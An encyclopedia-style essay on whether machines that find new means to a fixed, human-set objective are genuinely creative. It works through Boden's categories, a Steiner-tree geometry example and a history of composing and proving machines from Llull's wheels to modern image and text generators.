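# Machine Creativity: Whether Finding New Means to a Fixed Objective Is Genuine Creativity

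## What creativity means and what a fixed objective leaves open

Machine creativity, which researchers also call computational creativity, means machines making things that people would call creative if a person had made them, such as pictures, tunes, proofs, designs and moves in a game. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers all study it. In nearly all its successes, a person decided beforehand what the machine had to achieve. A Go program has to win at Go and cannot decide to play for beauty instead. A theorem-proving program has to prove the statement it is given. The machine contributes a way of achieving the goal, sometimes one that nobody had thought of.

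When a machine finds new means to an end that someone else has set, we can ask whether that is creative and whether it shows that the machine has a mind. The question about minds is older than computers, and William James posed it in 1890 as a matter of fixed ends and varying means. The two questions can have different answers, though people often treat them as one. A critic might grant that a machine's proof is a creative piece of mathematics and still see no mind behind it. Another might hold that only minds create, and would then have to decide whether the machine has a mind before deciding whether it is creative.

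### Products, processes and people

Much of the disagreement over creative machines arises because people use the word "creative" in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), people apply it to products (such as a design, a theory or an unexpressed idea), to processes (how somebody works) and to people. Most definitions start with the product, and count a process or a person as creative for producing creative products.

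Arguments about machine creativity go wrong when "creative" changes its meaning partway through. A spectator at a Go match who calls a startling move creative is describing a product. If the spectator later calls the machine creative, the word has a different sense. Applied to people, it usually means a lasting disposition, which takes more than one good performance to show. An engineer who objects that the program only multiplies large tables of numbers is describing the process, which doesn't change how good the move was.

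Moving from one sense to another isn't always a mistake, though. Suppose you call an intricate arrangement of stones on a beach creative, then learn that wind and waves put the stones there. You may still find it pretty, but you would probably stop calling it creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to illustrate a view it credits to Paul and Stokes. On this view, if a creative product has to come from a certain kind of process, then calling the product creative assumes something about how it came about. Philosophers widely agree that creativity requires some special process, but they disagree about which. The condition with the most declared supporters, that an agent must have made the thing, has only a handful.

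### New, valuable, surprising

Psychologists mostly use what they call the standard definition, under which a product is creative if it is both new and valuable or, in the usual wording, original and effective. The article of that name is still the most cited in the *Creativity Research Journal*, according to Kim and Runco's *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. The definition also requires value because newness alone is easy to achieve. A random string of letters is probably new, but it is worthless. Immanuel Kant made the same point about art in 1790, when he wrote of "original nonsense".

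Value is the harder half of the definition of creativity. Psychologists define it as usefulness, effectiveness or fitness for the task at hand. These definitions suit a machine with a set task very well, perhaps too well, since the task then determines what is valuable, such as a move that wins the game or a proof without gaps. Philosophers have tested the value condition on harmful inventions, such as an ingenious torture device that does nobody any good. Paisley Livingston argues that a creative thing need only be an effective means to its intended end, whatever that end is worth. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. It fails even at its own purpose, but they would still call it creative, provided that it is new and came about in the right way. If they are right, meeting a set objective is not what makes a machine's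 product creative, and some of a program's failed attempts may be as creative as its successful ones.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creative ideas as "new, surprising, and valuable". She also treats creativity as a matter of degree, and would rather ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, than whether it is creative.

Boden separates two senses of "new". An idea can be new to its maker, which she calls psychological creativity, or new in history, meaning that nobody is known to have had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden allows that it would perhaps be less so if an adult had steered the conversation and supplied parts of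 the idea. Anything new in history is also new to its maker, so the personal sense is more basic, and it is the one that matters for understanding how anybody comes to have an idea.

The personal sense of creativity is easy for a machine to meet. A program that starts with an empty memory has produced nothing before, so its first output is new to it. A program that has learned from a library of human writing is harder to judge because, as with Boden's adult with the hints, somebody has to find out which pieces of the output were already in that library.

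Boden distinguishes three kinds of surprise, each corresponding to a different way of arriving at ideas. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, and it surprises us as an unlikely event does. An example is Niels Bohr's comparison of the atom to the solar system.

Her other two types depend on what she calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking with its own rules, such as tonal harmony, the sonnet, or a theory in chemistry. *Exploratory* creativity finds something that the rules already allowed but nobody had noticed. When Dickens called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", he was using the fact that English grammar permits any number of adjectives before a noun. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules so that a previously impossible idea becomes possible. Chemists had assumed that organic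 molecules were open strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring. Boden considers this the deepest type, though she thinks that nearly all good professional work in art and science is exploratory, and that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring.

### Objective, search space, generate-and-test

Conceptual spaces have a close relative in computing. A *fixed objective* is an end, or a measure of success, that somebody settles before a system starts and that the system does not change. The *means* are whatever the system does or constructs in order to reach it. The *search space* is the set of candidate solutions that the system is able to consider, and the *search procedure* is the rule by which it picks the next candidate to look at. The simplest way of putting these to work is generate-and-test:

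1. Produce a candidate from the search space.
2. Measure it against the objective.
3. Keep it if it beats the best so far, and otherwise throw it away.
4. Go back to the start, until a candidate is good enough or the candidates or the time run out.

The system uses the objective only to measure answers. A machine can therefore recognise a good answer without knowing how to make one, just as someone who has learned the rules of chess can recognise checkmate without being able to play well.

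A small geometrical puzzle illustrates all of this. The task is to join the four corners of a unit square with the shortest possible network of lines. The general version, for any number of points, is named after the Swiss geometer Jakob Steiner, but *On the history of the Euclidean Steiner tree problem* (Brazil, Graham, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) traces it back to Joseph Gergonne, who posed it in the early nineteenth century as a question about linking cities by canals.

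In the obvious search space, every line runs straight from one corner of the square to another, and lines connect only at corners. Networks with loops can be ignored, since a loop always contains a line that can be removed. That leaves sixteen networks, and a program can produce and measure all of them. Four consist of three sides of the square and have length 3. The other twelve use at least one diagonal and have length 3.414 or 3.828. The shortest network in this space therefore has length 3, and further computing within it cannot find a shorter one.

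Now let lines connect away from the corners. The two diagonals cross in the middle, and if that crossing counts as a junction they join all four corners with a length of 2√2, about 2.828. A second junction does better still. Put two junctions on the horizontal line through the middle of the square, one a distance x in from the left side and the other the same distance in from the right. Join each to its two nearest corners, and join the junctions to each other. The total length is

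L(x) = 4√(x² + ¼) + (1 − 2x).

At x = 0 the figure is a letter H of length 3. At x = ½ the junctions merge in the centre and give the two diagonals again. In between, the length is smallest where its rate of change is zero, which happens when 4x/√(x² + ¼) = 2. This gives x = 1/(2√3), about 0.289, and a length of 1 + √3, about 2.732. Three lines meet at 120° at each junction. ThatsMaths' *The Steiner Minimal Tree* (2015) shows that a quarter turn of the figure gives another network of the same length. A third junction would not shorten the network, because Gergonne found that a shortest network through n points needs at most n − 2 added points.

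| Where lines may connect | Shortest network | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the four corners | Three sides | 3 |
| At the corners and one added junction | The two diagonals | 2.828 |
| At the corners and any number of added junctions | Two junctions, lines at 120° | 2.732 |

The objective throughout was to minimize total length, yet the best answer runs through two points that the problem statement does not mention.

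With four corners, the search procedure hardly matters. With ten points, there are a hundred million loop-free networks of direct links, but a program can build the shortest one without listing them all, by repeatedly adding the shortest link that joins two pieces not yet connected. Once added junctions are allowed, the problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Programs then use rules of thumb that, according to ThatsMaths, normally come within a few percent of the best length.

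A soap film can solve the problem too. If two sheets of glass are held a little apart by struts at the positions of the corners and dipped in soapy water, a film forms between the struts in flat sections that meet at 120°. The result is not always the shortest network. If the struts start as a long rectangle and are gradually moved into a square, the film keeps the layout it had in the rectangle, so which of the two equally short networks appears depends on how the struts were moved. Still, the film often produces the same network a clever student would, and few people would call it creative. Anyone who judges creativity by the product alone has to explain why the film isn't creative or accept that it is. Rudolf Arnheim and, in later work, Boden come close to accepting this, as both have called natural things such as trees and evolution creative.

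### Which type is the two-junction network?

Suppose a student or a program finds the network of length 2.732. If lines may connect only at corners, that network is impossible, so whoever found it had to drop a rule, much as Kekulé dropped the open string. This looks like transformation. If the space already included every network of straight lines in the plane, finding the answer was exploration, done by sliding x from 0 towards ½ and stopping at 0.289. It could also count as combination, because Evangelista Torricelli worked out in the seventeenth century where to put the single junction that best joins three points, also with lines at 120°, and the answer for the square looks like two of his junctions back to back.

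We cannot decide between these from the drawing, and Boden would accept much of this. In *Précis of The creative mind*, Boden (1994) argues that an idea is impossible only with respect to a particular conceptual space. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) conceded that there is no clear boundary between exploration and transformation, since any change of rule, however trivial, allows structures that were not possible before. Someone therefore has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

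In the same article, Boden discusses an objection, which she credits to the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins, that transformation is only exploration one level up. In the square example, if a program can also vary the number of junctions, trying none, then one, then two, getting from the sixteen corner-to-corner networks to the two-junction network is an ordinary step in a larger space.

Boden answers that exploration keeps all the initial rules of the space, while transformation changes some of them. That is a fair reply, but it requires an agreed list of initial rules. Nobody has such a list for a person, though a program has one in its code because a programmer chose the rules.

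That choice seems to matter more than the label. If the programmer allows only the sixteen networks, the program can't find the best answer, however long it runs. A programmer who lets the program place junctions has already had the idea that makes the puzzle interesting, and has left the machine to find the value 0.289. It is harder to judge a program that starts with corner-to-corner lines and arrives at junctions that nobody had given it as an option. It would have to change its own rules to get there, and a sceptic could then ask who wrote the rules for changing them.

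## Machines that composed, drew and proved theorems, from the Middle Ages to image generators

For most of the history of machines that produced verses or music, inventors chose the material in advance so that any selection from it would be acceptable, and left the selection to a user, a pair of dice or a spinning drum. These machines did no searching. Programs that could produce bad candidates and discard them arrived only with the computers of the 1950s. The machines can be compared by who set the goal, what the machine could vary, who judged the result and what people claimed for it at the time.

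The early claims rarely contain the word "creativity". In *A History of Creativity for Future AI Research*, Still and d'Inverno find that few people used the word until around the 1920s. It became a scientific term in 1950, when J. P. Guilford made it the subject of his presidential address to the American Psychological Association. Earlier inventors wrote of finding, composing and, in one case, conceiving.

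### Wheels, boxes and dice

Ramon Llull (about 1232–1316), a philosopher from Majorca, wanted to convert Muslims and Jews by argument. Earlier missionaries had argued from sacred texts, but Bonner explains in *What Was Llull Up To?* that the debates stalled over whose texts counted. Llull started instead from what all three religions accepted, such as God's goodness and greatness. In the final version of his system, which he called the Art and finished in 1308, each of nine letters stands for six concepts. B, for example, stands for goodness, difference, the question "whether?", God, justice and avarice.

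One of the figures in the Art has three concentric circles, each bearing the nine letters. The scribe drew the outer circle on the page and attached two discs of parchment or paper on top with string. Turning the discs lines up three letters. There are 84 ways to pick three different letters from nine, and Llull's full table has a column for each. Each letter contributes its first two concepts, making six per column. There are twenty ways to choose three concepts from six, so the table has 1,680 entries. One entry under B, C and D is the question of whether goodness is so great that it is eternal. The user then answers the question using Llull's definitions and rules.

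Llull instructed the user of his wheels to turn the circles in a fixed order and work through every combination, so chance plays no part. The wheels don't supply the answers, so the user also has to reason. "Without reasoning, the artist cannot make it work," Llull wrote of the person using the Art, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramon Llull* (2017). His instructions contradict two later descriptions of the wheels, both found in Dangerous Minds' *The 13th-century 'thinking machine' of Ramón Llull*. One is the label in the title, which people now often use, and the other is a quotation from Jorge Luis Borges, who took the wheels' principle to be "the methodical application of chance".

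In 1650 Athanasius Kircher, a Jesuit scholar in Rome, described a box of slats covered with numbers. Kircher promised that it could automatically set any text, in any language, for a choir of four voices. According to Cashner, in *About the Arca musarithmica*, the box had no automatic mechanism, and the user did all the work:

1. Divide the text into syllables and mark each one long or short.
2. Choose a plain or florid style, a mood (which determines the key) and a musical metre.
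3. Find the slat that fits the text, and copy from it a set of numbers for the pitches and a set of note lengths.
4. Turn the numbers into notes with the table for the chosen key, and write them under one another on four staves.
5. Move any notes that lie too high or too low for a voice, and add sharps and flats where the rules allow.

Kircher meant the box for people who knew no music, and it would probably have served them until the last step, fitting the voices. Cashner, who turned the system into a computer program, found the instructions for that step incomplete and had to invent a procedure that keeps the voices in range without awkward leaps. Another scholar, Carlo Mario Chierotti, thinks the box requires so much of its user that it does not count as a machine. Kircher claimed that music embodied the mathematical order of creation, and that anyone who picked one arrangement out of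 so many possible ones was imitating God. The only known piece made with the box is an example Kircher gave himself.

In the eighteenth century, publishers sold the same idea as a parlour game. Kirnberger, a former pupil of Bach, supplied tables for composing minuets with a single die in *Der allezeit fertige Polonoisen- und Menuettencomponist* (1757). The player throws the die sixteen times, and each throw selects one of six ready-made bars. For example, a three on the first throw selects bar 79. Kirnberger advertised an uncountable number of pieces, but the minuet tables can produce at most 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion.

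A better-known game appeared in Berlin in 1792. It uses two dice, whose total can take eleven values, and again has sixteen bars. Science News' *Mozart's Melody Machine* and many other sources give the number of possible waltzes as 11¹⁶, or 45,949,729,863,572,161. This figure counts some waltzes more than once, because some of the bars are identical. Technorama's *Musikalisches Würfelspiel*, a guide to a museum exhibit, points out that all eleven options for the eighth bar are the same and that the last bar has only two versions. There are therefore 2 × 11¹⁴, or 759,499,667,166,482, different waltzes. They are not equally likely, because a total of seven is six times as likely as a total of two.

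The publisher named Mozart as the dice game's inventor a year after Mozart's death. Technorama still invites visitors to "compose a real Mozart piece", but most scholars reject the attribution, according to Science News. A musical game in Mozart's handwriting does survive, probably from 1787, but it doesn't use dice. Noguchi argues in *Mozart - Musical Game in C K. 516f* that the player spells out a name, with each letter standing for a two-bar melody. Mozart's example appears to spell "Francisca".

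Whoever composed the bars for the 1792 musical dice game did the difficult part. Any option for the third bar, for example, had to follow any option for the second and lead into any option for the fourth. Once the bars were written this way, any series of dice rolls would produce a piece whose bars fit together.

### A verse "conceived in the mind of the machine"

John Clark, a printer and inventor from Somerset, built a machine that also made the choice. The Eureka, as he called it, composed lines of Latin verse in hexameter, the metre of Virgil. Accounts often date it to 1830–1843. *John Clark's Latin Verse Machine* (Sharples, 2023) dates his thirteen years of work to 1832–1845, though its conclusion has him starting in 1830. In April 1845 the machine went on show at the Egyptian Hall in London, where visitors paid a shilling to watch it.

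Inside a cabinet the size of a small bureau were six wooden drums, one for each word of the line. A cycle took about a minute:

1. A falling weight gives each drum a kick. The drums spin separately, and friction and temperature affect where each one stops.
2. Each drum carries rows of stiff wires, with one row for each word and one wire for each letter. The row that stops on top is the chosen word.
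3. Wooden staves with the alphabet written down the front drop onto the wires. A long wire stops its stave early, at a letter such as B, while a short one lets it fall as far as V or X.
4. Spectators see the line form letter by letter in six small windows.
5. The staves rise, and the drums spin again.

The words always come in the order adjective, noun, adverb, verb, noun, adjective, and Clark chose the words on each drum to fit the same place in the metre. He took this scheme, and some of the words, from a set of printed tables that John Peter had published in 1677 for schoolboys who knew no Latin. Peter's tables could produce 9⁶, or 531,441, lines. Clark's drums had 15, 16, 16, 18, 19 and 20 different words, enough for 26,265,600 lines. Displaying them all at one line a minute would take fifty years.

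Clark made stronger claims than Llull or Kircher had. In a booklet about the machine, he wrote that when the drums come to rest, the coming verse "is conceived in the mind of the machine", adding "if the expression be allowable". But he denied that the machine had any volition, intention or consciousness of its own existence. Charles Babbage, who was designing calculating engines in the same years, avoided ascribing mental powers to them, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that his Analytical Engine could originate nothing.

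The Eureka's mechanism undermines two of Clark's other claims. He insisted that the machine composed from separate letters, not ready-made words. Sharples describes how the falling staves gave that impression, although every word was already encoded in wire. Clark also wrote that the machine had never repeated a line. If all the lines were equally likely, it would have an even chance of at least one repeat after about 6,000 lines, because every new line can match any earlier one. It would produce that many in roughly two weeks if it ran continuously during the Egyptian Hall's seven hours a day.

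P. A. Nuttall, a correspondent of *The Athenaeum*, thought Clark's machine "little better than a mere puzzle". He said a schoolboy could write suitable words on slips of paper, sort them into six piles and draw one from each. Nuttall was right about the verses, since the piles would contain the same lines as the machine's drums. Clark replied that working with letters left more room for extension, and in a letter to his sister he imagined a second machine that would recombine the verses of the first. Sharples regards Clark as an early cognitive scientist because of such ideas. Clark did have a theory of composition, but the machine was a poor test of it because it could only pick from his own word lists.

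In 1952 Christopher Strachey wrote a program for the Manchester University computer that composed love letters on much the same plan. It chose at random between two sentence patterns, one of them "You are my" followed by an adjective and a noun, and filled the gaps from lists of words. It signed the letters "M.U.C.", for the computer, and one sentence reads "You are my avid fellow feeling." Strachey was interested in how varied the letters were, given such a simple scheme, and did not claim that the machine had feelings or literary gifts.

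### Programs that reject their own attempts

In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes compared the inventive mind to a spaniel that "ranges the field, till he finds a scent". Still and d'Inverno see this as the ancestor of later accounts of invention as search. The dice games and the Eureka had no scent to follow, because they could not tell a good result from a bad one. By the 1950s, computers could test what they produced. Boden recalls that the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer school, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, listed creativity, invention and discovery among its aims.

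Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw designed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. Its task was to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had derived mathematics from a few logical axioms. One could in principle generate every valid proof in turn and wait for the right theorem to appear, but the wait would be hopelessly long. The Logic Theorist started from the theorem and worked backwards:

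1. Try to turn an axiom or a theorem already proved into the target by putting other expressions in place of its letters.
2. If that fails, look for a known statement of the form "if A, then the target", and make A the new target.
3. If the target itself says "if A, then C", look for a known "if A, then B", and make "if B, then C" the new target.
4. Add the new targets to a list and repeat until one of them matches something known, or until time or memory runs out.

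A short example is the theorem "if p implies not-p, then not-p". One of the axioms is "if A or A, then A". Replacing A with not-p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". The book defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

In January 1956, Herbert Simon told a class that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. No computer had yet run their program, the Logic Theorist, and that month Simon's family and some students acted it out with instructions on cards. The program later proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and one of its proofs was shorter than the original. Simon wrote to Russell, who was delighted.

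Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, running at IBM by 1959, also worked backwards from the theorem. Its new feature was a diagram, supplied as coordinates. Before trying to prove that two angles were equal, the program checked whether they were equal in the diagram and skipped the attempt if they weren't, which cut out most of the search.

Writers on creativity often cite a proof, associated with this program, that a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC has equal angles at B and C. The proof compares triangle ABC with triangle ACB, which is the same triangle read in the other direction. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and the angle at A is shared, so the two are congruent and the angle at B equals the angle at C. This is shorter than the usual school proof, which draws an extra line from A to the middle of BC and compares the two halves.

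By Marvin Minsky's account, this proof came up in 1956, when he worked out on paper what a geometry program would do, before Gelernter's program existed. The popular story is that Gelernter's computer discovered it and surprised its programmer. The Greek mathematician Pappus had already given the proof in the fourth century. A person needs some insight to see one triangle as two, because they have to drop the assumption that the two triangles must be different. The procedure had no rule requiring them to be different.

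Also in 1956, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson at the University of Illinois used the university's ILLIAC computer to compose a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*. For much of the piece the program used generate-and-test, drawing a random number for the next note and checking the note against textbook rules of counterpoint, such as limits on leaps and on which intervals may sound together. If the note broke a rule, the program drew again, and after too many failures it discarded the passage and started again. For the last movement, Hiller and Isaacson used tables of probabilities for which interval should follow which. Listeners still had to judge whether a tune was good, because the rules only excluded wrong notes. Hiller and Isaacson modestly called each movement an "experiment".

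### Scoring what is interesting

Douglas Lenat's AM, which he described in his 1976 doctoral thesis, looked for new mathematics. Lenat gave it 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for finding and judging new ones. AM had no target theorem to work back from, so it kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and scored each for how promising it looked. It repeatedly took the task with the highest score and applied the relevant rules, which could produce examples, new concepts, conjectures and further scored tasks.

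After AM reached numbers and their divisors, one of its rules had it look at extreme cases. Only 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes. The primes soon turned up in other conjectures, which raised their score. The same rule led to numbers with unusually many divisors, which Lenat had not thought about, though Srinivasa Ramanujan had published a long study of them in 1915.

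AM could not prove anything, and its reputation suffered in 1984, when Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's thesis with the available details of the program and argued that the thesis overstated what the program could have done. Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed AM's success to the programming language Lisp. AM made new concepts by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp code, and Lisp is so close to mathematical notation that such changes often produce something meaningful. Lenat's choice of language had therefore made good mathematics common among the concepts AM could reach. At about the same time, another program, BACON, was recovering known laws of physics from data.

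Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also change its own rules of thumb. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of *Traveller*, a science-fiction war game with long and complex rules. The program chose a large number of slow, heavily armoured ships. Other players thought the fleet ridiculous, but it won, and EURISKO won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat had reviewed its results every morning and removed the bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40 per cent. Boden adds that a Lenat program designed a three-dimensional chip that earned a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to a skilled person.

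### Paintings, Bach and chess

The painter Harold Cohen began developing AARON in the late 1960s and worked on it for the rest of his life. He wrote rules for how the program should build up a drawing, and later for how bodies and plants fit together and how colours balance. AARON had no score to maximise. It could not see its pictures, so it relied on an internal record of what it had drawn. Major galleries showed its work, which progressed from line drawings to paintings that it coloured with brushes or rounded pads, and then to multicoloured prints.

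Boden quotes Cohen's remark that he was a first-class colourist but AARON was "a world-class colorist", and she reports that AARON used colour schemes he would not have dared to try. She takes this as evidence against the idea that a computer can do only what its programmer tells it to. But Cohen wrote in 1999 that he did not regard AARON as creative, and would not until it did something that could not be explained by what he had put into it.

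David Cope began Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, in 1981, while stuck on an opera commission. He entered scores by a single composer, and the program cut them into short segments and recorded how each voice moved from one segment to the next. It also looked for short patterns that recurred in several works, which Cope called signatures. To compose, it joined segments whose voices connected properly and placed the signatures where that composer tended to use them. EMI was in effect a musical dice game in which the program itself worked out which bars could follow each other.

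At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard three pieces: one by Bach, one by EMI in the style of Bach, and one by the music theorist Steve Larson. The listeners took EMI's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's. Many had been sure they could tell which was which, so the result shows that knowing who wrote a piece can affect how people hear it. A test with one audience and three pieces doesn't show that EMI composed as well as Bach.

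In the same year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. To choose a move, it generated its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on for many steps, examining some 200 million positions a second. It scored the position at the end of each line with a formula that combined thousands of features, such as material and the safety of the king. Then it worked backwards, assuming each side would pick its best move, and played the move with the best guaranteed score. Engineers and grandmasters had chosen the features and most of their weights.

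In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and strengthened its control of the position instead. Kasparov thought this so unlike a computer that he suspected human help. The logs IBM later published show the program changing its choice after a longer search lowered the score of the pawn-winning move. Kasparov resigned that game in a position analysts soon found he could have drawn. His reaction is good evidence that the move was surprising, but little evidence of how Deep Blue found it.

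### Learned rules

Hand-written rules worked better for chess and counterpoint than for language. JAPE, a program from the 1990s, made punning riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." According to Boden, it needed rules for nine types of joke and a network of more than 30,000 units, with information about meaning, sound, spelling, grammar and syllables. She wrote in 2009 that no AI system had access to the rich stock of concepts of an ordinary adult, and for that reason she considered combining familiar ideas the hardest type of creativity to model.

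Learning offered a way around this. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat him in the 1950s, and AlphaGo later learned to judge positions in Go. A language model learns by predicting the next word or piece of a word in a huge collection of text, and adjusting millions or billions of numbers whenever it predicts badly. Companies then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. To write, the model predicts a range of possible next pieces, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

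Most image generators of the early 2020s used a method called diffusion. During training, the computer adds random noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, with the user's description guiding each step. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same description. These generators work without hand-written rules about how bodies fit together, such as those Cohen wrote for AARON.

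Sharples asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, for original Latin verse. Within seconds it produced well-formed Latin, but the metre was wrong. Clark's machine almost never got the metre wrong because, apart from about three mistakes, he had put only words that fit the metre on its drums. GPT-3 had a far larger vocabulary, and nothing guaranteed that its words would fit. Later models were much better, and by 2026 people were also using them to write software and mathematical proofs.

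Claims that machines create now involved money and legal rights. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry portrait printed from a neural network's output, for $432,500. The Paris group Obvious had chosen the training pictures and the image, and had relied on code that the artist Robbie Barrat had put online, but much of the press presented the portrait as the work of an AI. In 2022 Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture made in the image generator Midjourney. He claimed authorship, saying he had revised his instructions at least 624 times, but the US Copyright Office refused to register the picture as it stood. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler instead named his program as the sole author of an image. A US appeals court ruled against him in 2025, holding that the law requires a human author.

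### What changed, and who set the end

| Machine | End, and who set it | What could vary | Who judged | Claim at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llull's wheels, 1308 | Llull: arguments to convert unbelievers | Combinations of concepts | The user, by reasoning | A general method for finding truth |
| Kircher's box, 1650 | Kircher and user: set a text to music | Ready-made patterns of notes | Kircher beforehand, then the user | Anyone can compose, in imitation of God |
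| Dice games, 1757 and 1792 | Publisher: a correct dance | Ready-made bars | Composer beforehand | Anyone can compose |
| Eureka, 1845 | Clark: a line of hexameter | Six words | Clark beforehand, then spectators | The machine conceives the verse |
| Love letters, 1952 | Strachey: a love letter | Words and sentence patterns | Readers | Simple rules give varied results |
| Logic Theorist, 1956 | Its designers: prove a given theorem | Steps of a proof | The program | A thinking machine |
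| Geometry program, 1959 | Gelernter: prove a given theorem | Steps of a proof | The program, using a diagram | A machine can prove school theorems |
| *Illiac Suite*, 1956 | Hiller and Isaacson: a string quartet | Notes | Written rules, then listeners | An experiment |
| AM, 1976 | Lenat: interesting mathematics | Concepts and conjectures | Written scores, then Lenat | Discovery |
| EURISKO, 1981 | Lenat: a winning fleet | Designs and its own rules | Simulated battles and Lenat | Joint credit |
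| AARON, from the late 1960s | Cohen: pictures in a style | Figures, layout, colour | Cohen and galleries | A world-class colourist |
| EMI, from 1981 | Cope: music in a composer's style | Segments of existing scores | Cope and listeners | New music in old styles |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | IBM: win at chess | Moves | Written formula, then the result | Kasparov suspected human help |
| Image and text generators, to 2026 | Companies and users: answer a request | Pixels or words | Learned predictions, ratings and users | From mere tool to sole author |

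The search spaces grew enormously, but a large space is useful only to a program that can find the good parts of it. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can in principle produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different passages of a hundred pieces, nearly all of them gibberish. The dice game can produce far fewer waltzes, but all of them are presentable. The method of judging the results therefore matters more than the number of possible results. Clark did his judging before the machine ran. The Logic Theorist could check each step of a proof as it went along. Image generators learned from millions of existing pictures what a picture usually looks like, which makes it harder to say whose work contributed what to their output.

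People set the objective in every row of the table, though some objectives were rather vague. A request for a sad picture of a harbour leaves far more open than an instruction to win at chess. With image generators, a company decides what the network learns to predict and a user decides what to ask for. AM comes closest to an exception, because nobody told it to study prime numbers. It selected that task from its own list, using scores that Lenat's rules assigned.

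## The view that finding new means to a given end is creativity

On one view of machine creativity, a system is creative if it finds a new and effective way to reach an end, whoever chose the end. On this view, the fixed objective people give a machine is like a commission. A director may tell a composer which scene needs music, but hardly anyone would call the music uncreative because the director asked for it.

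### Creative thinking as problem solving

Newell, Shaw and Simon, who designed the Logic Theorist, also had a theory of creativity, which they set out in *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959), a RAND Corporation report. They took creative thinking to be a special kind of problem solving. Liu (1996), writing about creativity in design, lists the conditions that make it special:

1. The product is new and valuable, either to the thinker or to the culture.
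2. The thinking is unconventional, so the thinker has to change or reject accepted ideas.
3. It takes strong motivation and persistence.
4. The problem was vague at first, and part of the work was to formulate it.

If creative thinking uses the same steps as ordinary problem solving, then a program that can take those steps can be creative. The Logic Theorist does well on the first condition, because one of its proofs was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. It is persistent, though "motivation" is an odd word to apply to a program. It does worst on the fourth condition, because people gave it each theorem in exact notation. Newell, Shaw and Simon admitted that their programs relied on programmers to supply their problems.

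They did suggest that the program had some power to choose problems, since it generates new statements to prove as it works backwards from a theorem. Critics who think creativity lies in finding problems reply that these statements are only parts of a problem someone else chose.

If the four conditions were strict requirements, they would exclude the program built by the people who proposed them. They make more sense as signs that some thinking is more creative than other thinking. Simon's account of ill-defined problems also makes the fourth condition less of an obstacle. According to Liu, he called a problem ill-defined if it has no definite test for a solution, no clear limit on what information is relevant and no set of allowed moves. A commission for a pleasant house is an example. The solver breaks it into smaller, well-defined problems, perhaps about cost, floor area and daylight,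 and solves those. In 1973 Simon argued that the boundary between well-defined and ill-defined problems is vague, and that there was no reason to think machines would need new techniques to solve ill-defined ones.

That may be right about the techniques, but somebody still has to decide that cost, floor area and daylight are what make a house pleasant. A program given those three measures does not make that decision.

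### Judging the product alone

In a 2020 article, the psychologist Teresa Amabile wrote that "judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from". On her view, if the judges find a product new for its field and appropriate to some task, we have to accept their judgment. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call this the product-first view in *Creativity Reconsidered*.

One point in favour of this view is that people can judge a work unfairly when they know too much about its origin, as the Oregon concert with EMI's imitation of Bach suggested. Liu repeats Marvin Minsky's joke that we call a result creative until we see how it was produced. If understanding the mechanism were enough to rule out creativity, a complete account of the brain would rule it out in people too.

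A fixed objective can also show that people have misjudged a new method. In 2006 the chess program Deep Fritz played an odd rook manoeuvre against the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and commentators ridiculed it as the play of a weak amateur. The manoeuvre provoked weaknesses near Kramnik's king, which the program exploited with an attack on the other side of the board. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, use the game to show how limited human creativity can be. They also cite an experiment in which chess players who had a familiar solution in mind missed better ones and played about one standard deviation below a control group. A program that works differently from a person may not have the same blind spots, though one trained on human examples could learn some of them.

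We can judge the steps of a piece of work separately from the result. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) imagine a chef who invents a new way to cut carrots for a stew that tastes the same as before. Ordinary steps can also add up to a surprising result. Judging by outputs alone, they accept that language models working as agents, which plan and use tools over many steps, are creative in Boden's combinational and exploratory senses. They deny that these agents have transformational creativity, because a language model samples from patterns in human writing.

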